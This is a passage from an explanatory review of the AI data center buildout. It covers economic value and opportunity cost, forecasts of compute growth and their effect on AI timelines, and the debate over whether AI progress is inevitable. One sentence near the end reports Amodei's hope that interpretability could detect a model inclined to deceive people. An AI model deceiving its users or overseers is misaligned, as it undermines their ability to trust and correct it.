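These figures measure the economic activity that construction creates, not the value of what companies build. A hospital assembled from imported parts may save lives for fifty years but add little to this year's GDP, while paying people to dig holes and refill them adds their full wages. The small effect on GDP weakens the argument that the country needs data centers for the growth their construction brings, but it doesn't mean they are a waste, because Furman also left out any productivity gains from AI.

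The productivity gains so far look modest. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found only small effects and attributed the recent improvement in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. If the United States gained 0.15 points a year for ten years, its annual output would end up about $500 billion higher, given the current size of its economy. That is a large benefit but less than the $840 billion companies already spend each year on the buildout, which makes much more sense as a bet that future AI will be far more useful.

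Gartner (2026) expects AI companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12 percent return, but Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion, as Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*.

The comparison is a serious warning for investors, but its 2030 cutoff makes the situation look worse than it is. It counts the full cost of a data center that opens in late 2030 but almost none of its revenue. Gartner thinks the owners could reach a 12 percent return by the end of 2032 at the earliest. Revenue forecasts are also uncertain when sales can jump as quickly as Anthropic's did in early 2026.

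Revenue can understate or overstate social value. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would have paid $50 gains $30 that no company records. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) points to large consumer gains from the internet, which Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Investors can lose money on something that benefits nearly everyone else, and a company can make a profit while its neighbors pay part of the cost.

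### Could the money have done something better?

The British writer Grace Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, argues that the $1 trillion technology companies have spent since the start of the boom could have gone to renewable energy, new medicines or housing. This is an argument from *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative people give up when they make a choice. Even useful data centers can be a mistake if the same resources would have been more useful elsewhere.

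Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned AI construction in the United States will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than in the railroad, electricity or highway booms.

But Blakeley compares data centers with the best alternative, and the most likely alternative may be much less attractive. If Meta canceled a data center, it might return the money to its shareholders, who could spend it on holidays or other shares. The factories that make advanced chips also can't switch to making houses. Better alternatives are more realistic where data centers compete directly with other projects for electricians, power equipment or loans.

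There are signs of such competition. Furman finds that private investment outside data centers and computing equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22 percent after adjusting for costs, and warehouse construction fell 13 percent. The mechanism Brainard (2025) gives in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* is that AI companies' demand for capital raises the cost of borrowing for everyone else. It is unclear how much of the decline this explains, because some of those projects might have been canceled anyway.

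### Is a willing customer enough?

Blakeley anticipates the reply that capital goes to AI because AI is the most profitable use for it. There is a sound argument for this reply. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 to provide, and a drug company pays $3 for it but would have paid up to $5. The seller gains $1 and the drug company gains $2, so society is better off by $3 if nobody else is affected. If every hour is like this, the total amount of computing needs no separate justification.

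*The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot* (Lorica, 2026) makes a practical version of this case. Lorica notes that profitable companies are paying for much of the construction and that some new centers already have customers. He thinks computing could become a basic input, like electricity, whose value wouldn't depend on any one AI company succeeding. He concedes that data centers strain power systems and burden the towns around them.

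Those costs matter because the drug company's $3 doesn't compensate anyone outside the sale. AI researchers had already criticized the carbon emissions and water use of large models, and these can make a sale harmful overall even when both parties gain.

Higher prices are less clearly a cost to society. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reports that demand from AI has raised the price of memory chips, and that consumer electronics cost more as a result. But the extra money buyers pay goes to the chip makers, so the price rise is mainly a transfer. It may be unfair, but it isn't a loss to society in the way that pollution is.

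The biggest cost to outsiders could be the danger of catastrophe, which the price of a chip doesn't include. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth about $1,000 per person. If a year of AI development carried that chance of killing everyone, the cost to Americans alone would be about $340 billion, or 40 percent of annual spending on data centers. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely.

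Market power also weakens the reply. Blakeley argues that giant companies can accept years of losses because they expect to dominate the market later, as Amazon did. Suppose two companies can each spend $10 billion for an even chance at a market worth $30 billion in profit. Each expects $15 billion on average, so both spend the money. If either company alone would have served customers equally well, the public gained nothing from the second $10 billion.

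But Blakeley adds that the labs face strong competition from one another and from cheap Chinese models, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely and lowers prices for customers. Market power can even lead to too little computing. Nvidia's high margins raise chip prices, so some buyers go without chips they would have bought at a price closer to cost.

The reply also depends on investors knowing what they are risking. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the capital spending of five large technology companies should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their businesses generate. Builders are relying more on leases, joint ventures and private loans. In a typical arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data center and leases it to a technology company. The loan may not appear among the technology company's debts, even if the technology company has promised to cover some of the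 losses. If lenders underestimate the danger, they charge too little interest, and companies build centers that wouldn't have been worth building at an interest rate that reflected the risk.

In Furman's simulation, an end to both the data center boom and the AI stock gains would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the following year, well short of a recession. But Furman warns in *What If?*, his page on the simulations, that the Federal Reserve's model handles the financial system poorly. The model is least reliable for the kind of danger Van Nieuwerburgh describes.

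### The next data center, and how soon

Much of the evidence for AI's usefulness concerns computing that already exists. A hospital that saves lives with today's models has good reason to keep using them, but the next data center may not save as many. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that current models are good enough for nearly all ordinary business uses. They cite a report that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. They also warn of a glut if, for example, companies build 1,000 data centers when customers can support only 100.

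By contrast, the chip shortage of early 2026 suggests that one more data center would have had customers, though it doesn't measure the costs to other people. A hundred more data centers might not all have had customers, and neither Gartner's total nor the current rental price is enough to determine where building should stop.

Building quickly is more expensive, because chips are improving so fast that a company that can wait a year pays about a third less for the same amount of computing. Lorica admits that a rush for electricity could also keep old coal and gas plants running longer. He argues that AI companies could pay for power lines and generators that would remain useful if demand for AI fell. That is a better argument for building the power supply early than for buying chips early, since chips soon become outdated.

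Companies still have strong reasons to hurry, but part of what they gain is an advantage over competitors. MacCarthy and Klaus describe the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as a prisoner's dilemma in which both spend enormous sums on ever smaller improvements. They think slower construction could help both companies by making each less likely to lose customers to the other. If both received their new chips a year late, neither would fall behind the other, but the public would lose a year of better AI. That year would matter a great deal to people who could have used the AI to treat a fatal disease, though for most current business uses it would probably matter much less to the public than to the company that wanted to be first.

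## Whether forecasts may assume continued growth, 2024–2026

People who disagree about how much computing power the world should have can still agree about how much it will have. Since 2024, the debate over forecasts has mostly been about whether they can safely assume that the past decade's growth will continue.

### Straight lines on a graph

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for assuming continued growth. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that expecting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2-fold a year and that better algorithms were adding another 3.2-fold gain. Multiplied together, these gave a tenfold yearly gain in *effective compute*, which counts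 better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

Computing power has kept growing for more than ten years despite many obstacles. When a neural network was too big for one chip's memory, engineers split it across several. Google reportedly trained one of its Gemini models across several data centers. A critic can list today's obstacles but not the solutions, because nobody has found them yet, and an equally worrying list could have been written in 2016. Anyone who predicts that growth is about to stop should therefore explain why the next obstacle is harder than the earlier ones.

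A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a good record is worth to someone who knows nothing else. After n good years, the chance that the next k years will all be good is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

By 2024 the growth of AI computing had lasted about 12 years. The formula gives it a 93 percent chance of lasting one more year, 68 percent of lasting until 2030, and 39 percent of lasting another 20 years. Even these odds may be too high, since people choose to study this trend partly because it has lasted.

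The formula also does not account for the cause of the trend. By the late 1960s the speed record for flying machines had been rising for about 60 years, so the formula would have given an 86 percent chance of another ten years of increases, but the curve then flattened. A forecaster therefore has to check what further growth would require.

### What growth to 2030 would require

The most thorough check of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The largest training runs at the time took about 5×10²⁵ operations, and their size was growing fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply their size by 4⁶, or about 4,000, to roughly 2×10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The paper estimates the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

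For electricity, they started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed about 27 megawatts to train. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or around 6 gigawatts. They projected that US data centers would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with ordinary computing taking 60 of those. If one company got a third of the remaining 30 and used 80 percent of its share for a single run, it would have about 8 gigawatts. It would probably have to spread the run over several sites, since they expected one site to get 5 gigawatts at most.

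They thought the bottleneck in chip production was less the processors than the high-speed memory beside each processor and the packaging that joins the two. They expected production to grow between 30 and 100 percent a year. In the middle case, one company could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run. They were right about the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that memory and packaging had limited production in 2025.

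For data, they estimated that the web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest training set of 2024. Since a model's size should grow in proportion to its data, 30 times the data supports a model 30 times as large, and training it takes 900 times as much computation. Images and video might triple the supply of data.

The remaining limit is delay. A model learns from its data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the network's layers in order before the next can start. Adding chips does little to shorten that wait, which limits how much training can fit into a few months.

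| Limit | Largest possible training run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Electricity at several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delay | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Electricity was likely to stop growth first, followed by chips, and the researchers concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be possible. Their low estimates for electricity, chips and data all fall below that figure, so the trend could also fail earlier. But they left out data generated by AI models and assumed no emergency program of power plant construction. For electricity, time was a bigger problem than money, because a new transmission line takes about ten years, while they expected the power supply to cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips.

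The study deliberately left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so it supports the claim that growth *can* continue, not that it will. Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, was about two and a half times above the fourfold path in July 2025, but companies have disclosed too little since then to show whether they have kept to that path.

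### Why growth might slow anyway

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by two Epoch AI researchers, argues that investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding about the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Each round takes longer than the one before. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands within about half a year, but a very large data center takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four or five.

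The researchers estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the wait. With these delays, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, instead of around 2030 if its past growth had continued.

They acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large. There are also signs that builders can shorten the wait. Musk's xAI finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days. The article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site, but in Epoch AI's newer forecast, the site will be running on a very large scale by January 2028.

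The leading labs also can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. If both labs grew fourfold a year from a combined 20 percent share, and the world's compute kept tripling, they would have more than 80 percent within five years. For the labs to keep growing fourfold after that, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of current world output. Epoch AI's Josh You thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

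*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an internet forum, gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Matching the progress made in about six years at the current pace would then take another 20 to 25 years.

Even so, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that growth would probably continue to 2030 on all the main trends. This conflicts less with the lead-time argument than it seems to, because a lab whose total computing power is growing more slowly can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking chips from other work.

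Total computing power can keep growing, though more slowly, even when spending on chips does not. If companies buy a million chips every year, they have one million after the first year, two million after the second and three million after the third. The total doubles in the second year and rises by half in the third. A forecast that computing power will keep rising is therefore much safer than a forecast that it will keep multiplying at the current rate.

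### Several trends at once

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI explained in October 2026 that the sixfold growth of 2023 reflected a rush for Nvidia's new H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown could be due to chance, or to a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts.

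Whether computing power is "slowing down" depends on which quantity the speaker has in mind. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists some of the others:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2.6× | Year to mid-2026 |
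| Capacity to run AI agents on those chips | 4.6× | Year to mid-2026 |

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips if each run takes a larger share of them or lasts longer. That can't go on indefinitely. If the largest run used 2 percent of the world's chips today, and runs stopped getting longer, at these growth rates the largest run would use about half of them in five years.

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and running them uses chips differently from training a model. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of everything the agent has read and written so far. The chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait for this data, so faster memory lets a chip run more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put the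 growth in total memory speed at 4.1-fold a year and in arithmetic at 3.4-fold. Chip sales could therefore mislead someone forecasting how much work AI will do in 2028, and the figures for agents could mislead someone forecasting the size of the next model.

### What a slowdown would do to AI timelines

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*. A system's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

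In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = a × (1 + b) × growth of compute

where a measures how much the time horizon gains from extra effective compute, and b how much algorithms gain from extra experiments. Growth here means the rate of doubling, so halving it makes each doubling take twice as long. The researchers' estimates are about 0.45 for a and 0.95 for b, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. In OpenAI's actual history, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier was close to 1. Either way, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

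A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI system had a time horizon of two hours in mid-2025. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, it needs 6.4 doublings. If compute keeps to its trend until the start of 2028, 4.3 of those doublings are over by then, and the date of the rest depends on what happens next:

| Growth of compute from 2028 | Time horizon doubles every | One-month tasks |
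|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months | Early 2029 |
| Half the earlier rate | 14 months | Mid-2030 |
| A quarter of the earlier rate | 28 months | Late 2032 |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they forecast that a system will succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slower growth.

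Two people who agree about everything in AI except the future supply of chips could disagree by years about when AI will be able to do a month's work. Forecasts that assume continued growth should therefore state that assumption.

The researchers tested only part of the model, using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but leveled off somewhat among the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown would delay the one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

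A more basic difficulty is that compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, the same kind of pattern that made Wright's law and Moore's law impossible to tell apart. Because compute never slowed in that period, the data can't show how much of the progress would have happened if it had. The conclusion therefore rests on the assumption that better algorithms depend on compute alone. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips.

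Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which better algorithms depend on human researchers as well as on experiments. With OpenAI's staff growing about 1.6-fold a year, they calculated that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But if AI systems took over much of the research, the supply of research labor could grow far faster than a company's staff, and progress would depend less on compute.

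However, AI systems that do research also run on chips, and they could propose more experiments than a lab has the computing power to run. They might make progress less dependent on larger training runs while giving labs another reason to buy hardware.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts that extended the growth in hardware have done well so far. Aschenbrenner expected the largest AI cluster of 2026 to use about a gigawatt and to match roughly a million H100s. Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 megawatts in September and the capacity of 1.5 million H100s in November. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch AI had projected. Labs' budgets don't yet show the predicted slowdown in the growth of their computing power. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when the lead-time article came out, and by November 2026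 Epoch AI put the rate at threefold. But most of the predicted delay falls near the end of the decade, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

Extending a straight line can also produce a forecast that is too low. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. Suppose one has $9 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while the other has $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecast that extended the first year's combined rate would therefore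 be far too low.

### Using a forecast to make a decision

A long run of correct forecasts about computing power makes the next one more believable without adding anything to the case for building more.

A forecast of growth also contains assumptions about what people will decide. Epoch AI names tight regulation and a change of mood among investors as credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend. A prediction of continued growth is therefore partly a prediction that governments won't restrict it. A legislator considering a restriction can't cite the forecast as proof that restricting growth is pointless, because the forecast depends on legislators not doing so.

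Some numbers that people use as forecasts were never meant to be. Greenstein (2026), in the Technology Policy Institute article *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, traces one such number to Van Nieuwerburgh's study of how companies might finance the AI buildout. The study's latest version assumes 188 gigawatts of US data centers by 2032, at a cost of nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP a year. A September draft had put the cost above $10 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh needed a figure for the buildout to study its financing, but people online repeated the result as a prediction.

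Greenstein distinguishes a *scenario*, which describes what would follow from certain assumptions, from a forecast, which estimates how likely several outcomes are after accounting for prices, shortages, politics and competitors' reactions. Whitfill and colleagues were careful to call their own slowdown mainly illustrative. The distinction matters because officials rely on forecasts when they approve power lines, electricity rates, tax breaks and water supplies. Greenstein considers it plausible that companies will build only half as much as the scenario assumes. A state that treated the scenario as a forecast could therefore prepare for twice the construction that takes place, although the spare power lines might then attract some of the missing data centers.

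## The claim that AI's future is already fixed, and its critics, 2025–2026

In October 2025 the three founders of Mechanize argued in *The future of AI is already written* that people's decisions hardly matter in the long run. Barnett and colleagues compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

The essay is about technology in general and the automation of work in particular, and it barely mentions computing power. But if the founders are right, someone will eventually buy all the chips that full automation requires. Their argument has four premises:

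1. Inventors often make the same invention independently at about the same time.
2. Civilizations that never met developed similar technologies.
3. Societies have failed to hold back technologies that had no good substitute.
4. Machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that only help them.

They conclude that someone will automate virtually all jobs, and that the only choice left is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

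### Do all societies invent the same things?

Besides the aluminum process, the essay's examples of simultaneous invention include the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each first ran in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay also quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and single ones needed a special explanation.

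Bell and Gray were both working in the United States to improve the telegraph, for the same market and with the same science. So the telephone shows that adding or removing one inventor makes little difference when a society is already working toward an invention, but not that every society would work toward it.

In the essay's only example about computing, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the world first had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, which suggests that new models follow soon after the chips they need. But Nvidia's revenue reflects what its customers decided to buy. In this example, Barnett and colleagues take for granted the growth in computing power that critics want someone to justify.

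Isolated civilizations are better evidence, because they couldn't copy each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, tax officials and professional soldiers. But these similarities took a very long time to appear. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica, so this evidence supports only a claim about what happens eventually.

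The longest reply was *Technocalvinism* by Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, a startup that builds AI for individual users. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago focuses on the wheel, which the essay he is answering lists among the technologies that several civilizations developed independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but still carried their goods instead of carting them.

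Some historians think people in the Americas didn't use wheeled transport before Europeans arrived because they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. But llamas are small, and Inca roads often climbed mountains by stairs, so wheels may have been much less useful there than in Spain. That would fit the idea that societies follow incentives, but not the idea that they all end up with the same technologies.

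The wheel is also a useful case for the dispute about computing, because the Mesoamericans knew how to make wheels and made very few.

### Technologies without substitutes

Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have stopped some technologies. They answer that nuclear power was easy to hold back because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job nearly as cheaply. In their view, the real test is a technology that can do something nothing else can. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any alternative, and many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to prevent this.

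They add three cases in which control failed:

- Catholic monarchies censored printers in the 15th and 16th centuries but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism.
- Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.
- In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread online.

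They acknowledge that human cloning looks like an exception. But cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their claim.

The argument from missing substitutes is the best part of the essay because it explains why some restraints last and others collapse. It also fits the supersonic airliner, which countries gave up easily when slower jets were cheaper.

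Nuclear weapons are a weaker example than the essay suggests. Only nine countries have them, and most governments that considered or started a weapons program abandoned it. A defender of the essay can reply that Germany and Japan had a substitute, the promise of American protection. That is probably true, but if a treaty counts as a substitute for a bomb, an arrangement between countries might also count as one for more computing power.

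The countries that kept nuclear weapons also cut their combined stockpile by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 by 2025, although they still knew how to build more. The quantity of a technology can therefore fall sharply even when the technology can't be eliminated, and the dispute about computing power is largely about quantity.

In the other three cases, the authorities tried to control things that people could easily copy, such as pamphlets, drawings and software. A trained AI model is also easy to copy once someone releases it. Advanced chips are hard to copy because only a few enormous factories can make them, so in that respect they are more like enriched uranium than encryption software.

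Drago's main objection is that the thesis narrows as the essay goes on. The essay opens with the claim that technologies appear "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are in place, but by the end only those that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" are unstoppable. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because, whenever people don't develop a technology, defenders of the thesis can say the technology's advantage wasn't decisive.

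Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is good practice. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair only if defenders judge a technology's advantage by whether people adopted it. They could instead estimate the advantage beforehand, as Dafoe's theory of competition also requires. For example, they could say how far a country's economy would have to fall behind before its government dropped its limits on AI. The essay contains nothing that specific, so as it stands Drago is right.

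Drago's other main case is renewable energy. Solar and wind power used to cost much more than coal, but governments subsidized them, and they now compete on price. This doesn't refute the narrower thesis, which makes an exception for energy because it has substitutes. But it shows that whether a substitute exists is partly up to us, since subsidies turned solar power into a good substitute for coal.

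Drago wants people to do the same for AI, by developing systems that help workers before other systems replace them. He suggests assistants trained on one person's data, and specialized tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose to systems that replace workers. They argue that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This argument is persuasive if the robots are cheap, but less so for jobs in which customers insist on a human or the law requires one.

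Even if Drago's alternative succeeds, it may not reduce demand for computing power. He imagines billions of personal AI models trading and negotiating for their users, and all of them would need chips.

The essay's remaining premises don't show that people can only hasten AI or wait for it. Individual inventors are often replaceable, and countries find it very hard to give up a uniquely powerful technology completely and forever. But people can also delay AI, limit how much of it is built or change its form, and the essay itself concedes that delay and regulation may be possible.

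### Can one person change the course of technology?

Another critic, Ilija Lichkovski, argued that a small number of people and moments have most of the influence on history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm and did not report an attack. Lichkovski argued that there might have been a nuclear war if Petrov had followed the rules, and concluded that many such turning points together make history less predictable.

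A colleague who writes as senyakk replied in *Human agency at stake* that this overrates the will of individuals. Societies have to produce things to survive, and over time they find better ways of doing so, whoever is in charge. Chance can affect how long this takes. Cornelis Drebbel built a steerable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat until almost two centuries later, because the technology to propel it and keep a crew alive was missing. On this view automation is inevitable, but it is not settled in advance who will own the machines and who will benefit from them.

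Petrov's decision is weak evidence about technology because, although it may have saved civilization, it didn't change the order in which people invent things. The effects of turning points may also cancel out rather than add to uncertainty, so Lichkovski would need to show that choices about technology compound.

But senyakk's argument also has a gap, because people don't necessarily develop every technology that would be useful. Even if a technology is inevitable, the amount of it that people build may vary widely. The colleague also makes an exception for a catastrophe that destroys humanity or throws it back to the Stone Age, which is the kind of event Petrov may have prevented.

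Individuals probably influence the growth of computing power most where they control large budgets. A few boards approve much of the world's spending on AI chips, so their choices are less likely to cancel each other out.

### "It will happen anyway"

If full automation is coming, a company might argue that it may as well build the technology, since someone else otherwise would. Barnett and colleagues don't rely on this argument alone, since they also expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. Drago still accuses them of using inevitability to escape blame, and insists that people remain responsible for their choices whatever their incentives.

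*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, accepts that the outcome may be fixed but argues that how we reach it matters. The United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent of Britain sooner or later. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also concedes that if AI is slowed, people will die whom better technology could have saved. It argues that Mechanize should defend going faster instead of posing as one of the "innocent agents of gravity".

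One company can change when a technology arrives. Mechanize sells simulated tasks on which AI models practice. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic tasks will soon hold back the newest training methods, and says the company wants to remove that obstacle. If Mechanize takes credit for speeding up progress, it can't also claim that its work makes no difference. Even if a competitor would have removed the obstacle three months later, Mechanize would have sped up progress by three months. About 15 million people die in that time, so anyone who expects AI to cure aging can't call the difference trivial, and neither can anyone who thinks safety researchers need more time.

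How much a chip buyer affects the world's computing power depends on the time period. If a company cancels an order for 100,000 chips while the factories are sold out, its rivals buy them and the world's computing power stays the same. Over several years, chip makers may respond to weaker demand by planning fewer factories. Rivals might then buy 70,000 of the chips, and nobody would make the other 30,000. The excuse that rivals would buy the chips anyway is therefore much better for a single purchase during a shortage than for a policy of buying more every year.

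Skilled people may be harder to replace than orders for chips. Drago notes that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another half a billion. Nobody would pay that much for someone easy to replace. But the price may mostly reflect Meta's wish to catch up with other companies. If the researcher would have done similar work elsewhere, the move made little difference to the field, even though it made a big difference to Meta.

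A company can also affect the form a technology takes. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Drago points out that this was not the most profitable choice. If another company had discovered the design and kept it secret, fewer companies might now be competing for chips.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams used an example to test whether being replaceable is an excuse. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with more enthusiasm. Accepting the job looks right if only the results matter. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, because George would be giving up what he believes in and doing the work himself.

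Some people at AI companies reason, as George might, that it is better for a careful person to have the job than a careless one. This argument is stronger than the one from replaceability, but it depends on the opposite claim, that who takes the job makes a difference. Supporting it therefore requires evidence that the careful person acts differently from the one who would have taken the job.

People who care only about results should accept the replaceability excuse when the replacement would be identical in timing, form and safety, which is rare. Most people also think it matters who does the harm. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle can't defend the purchase by saying the next customer would have bought it.

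### How company leaders put it

The heads of the leading AI companies have also said that AI's progress can no longer be stopped. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He argued that the least likely part of the work is already done, because the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 "will take us very far".

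Nobody can undo those discoveries, so they are a good reason to expect further progress, but not to think that the number of data centers is beyond anyone's control. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* nevertheless summarized Altman as revealing that artificial general intelligence "is now inevitable". By July 2026, he was already thinking about what would come after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

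Amodei made a more careful version of the claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He called the technology's progress "inexorable", but wrote that people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce AI to society.

Amodei particularly wanted to speed up *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. He compared its goal to an MRI scan that could reveal whether a model was inclined to deceive people. He expected such scans to become reliable within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought chip controls could secure the United States a lead of one or two years over China, which might give researchers enough time to finish the work. Without the controls, he expected both countries to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make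 any slowdown essentially impossible.

This is a better argument than Mechanize's because it specifies what people can change. For a country that is ahead, that includes the speed.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argues that stopping AI development won't work because the recipe for powerful systems is so simple that they almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computation. If he is right, keeping the recipe secret would achieve little, but computation would be one of the few ingredients that governments could withhold, as the chip policy he advocates assumes.

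Quartz quotes another line from the essay, in which Amodei calls what is coming a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also admits in the essay that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines. He is therefore more certain that powerful AI will come than he is about the timing, which investors need to know when deciding whether to pay for a data center.

### What researchers have found in the language

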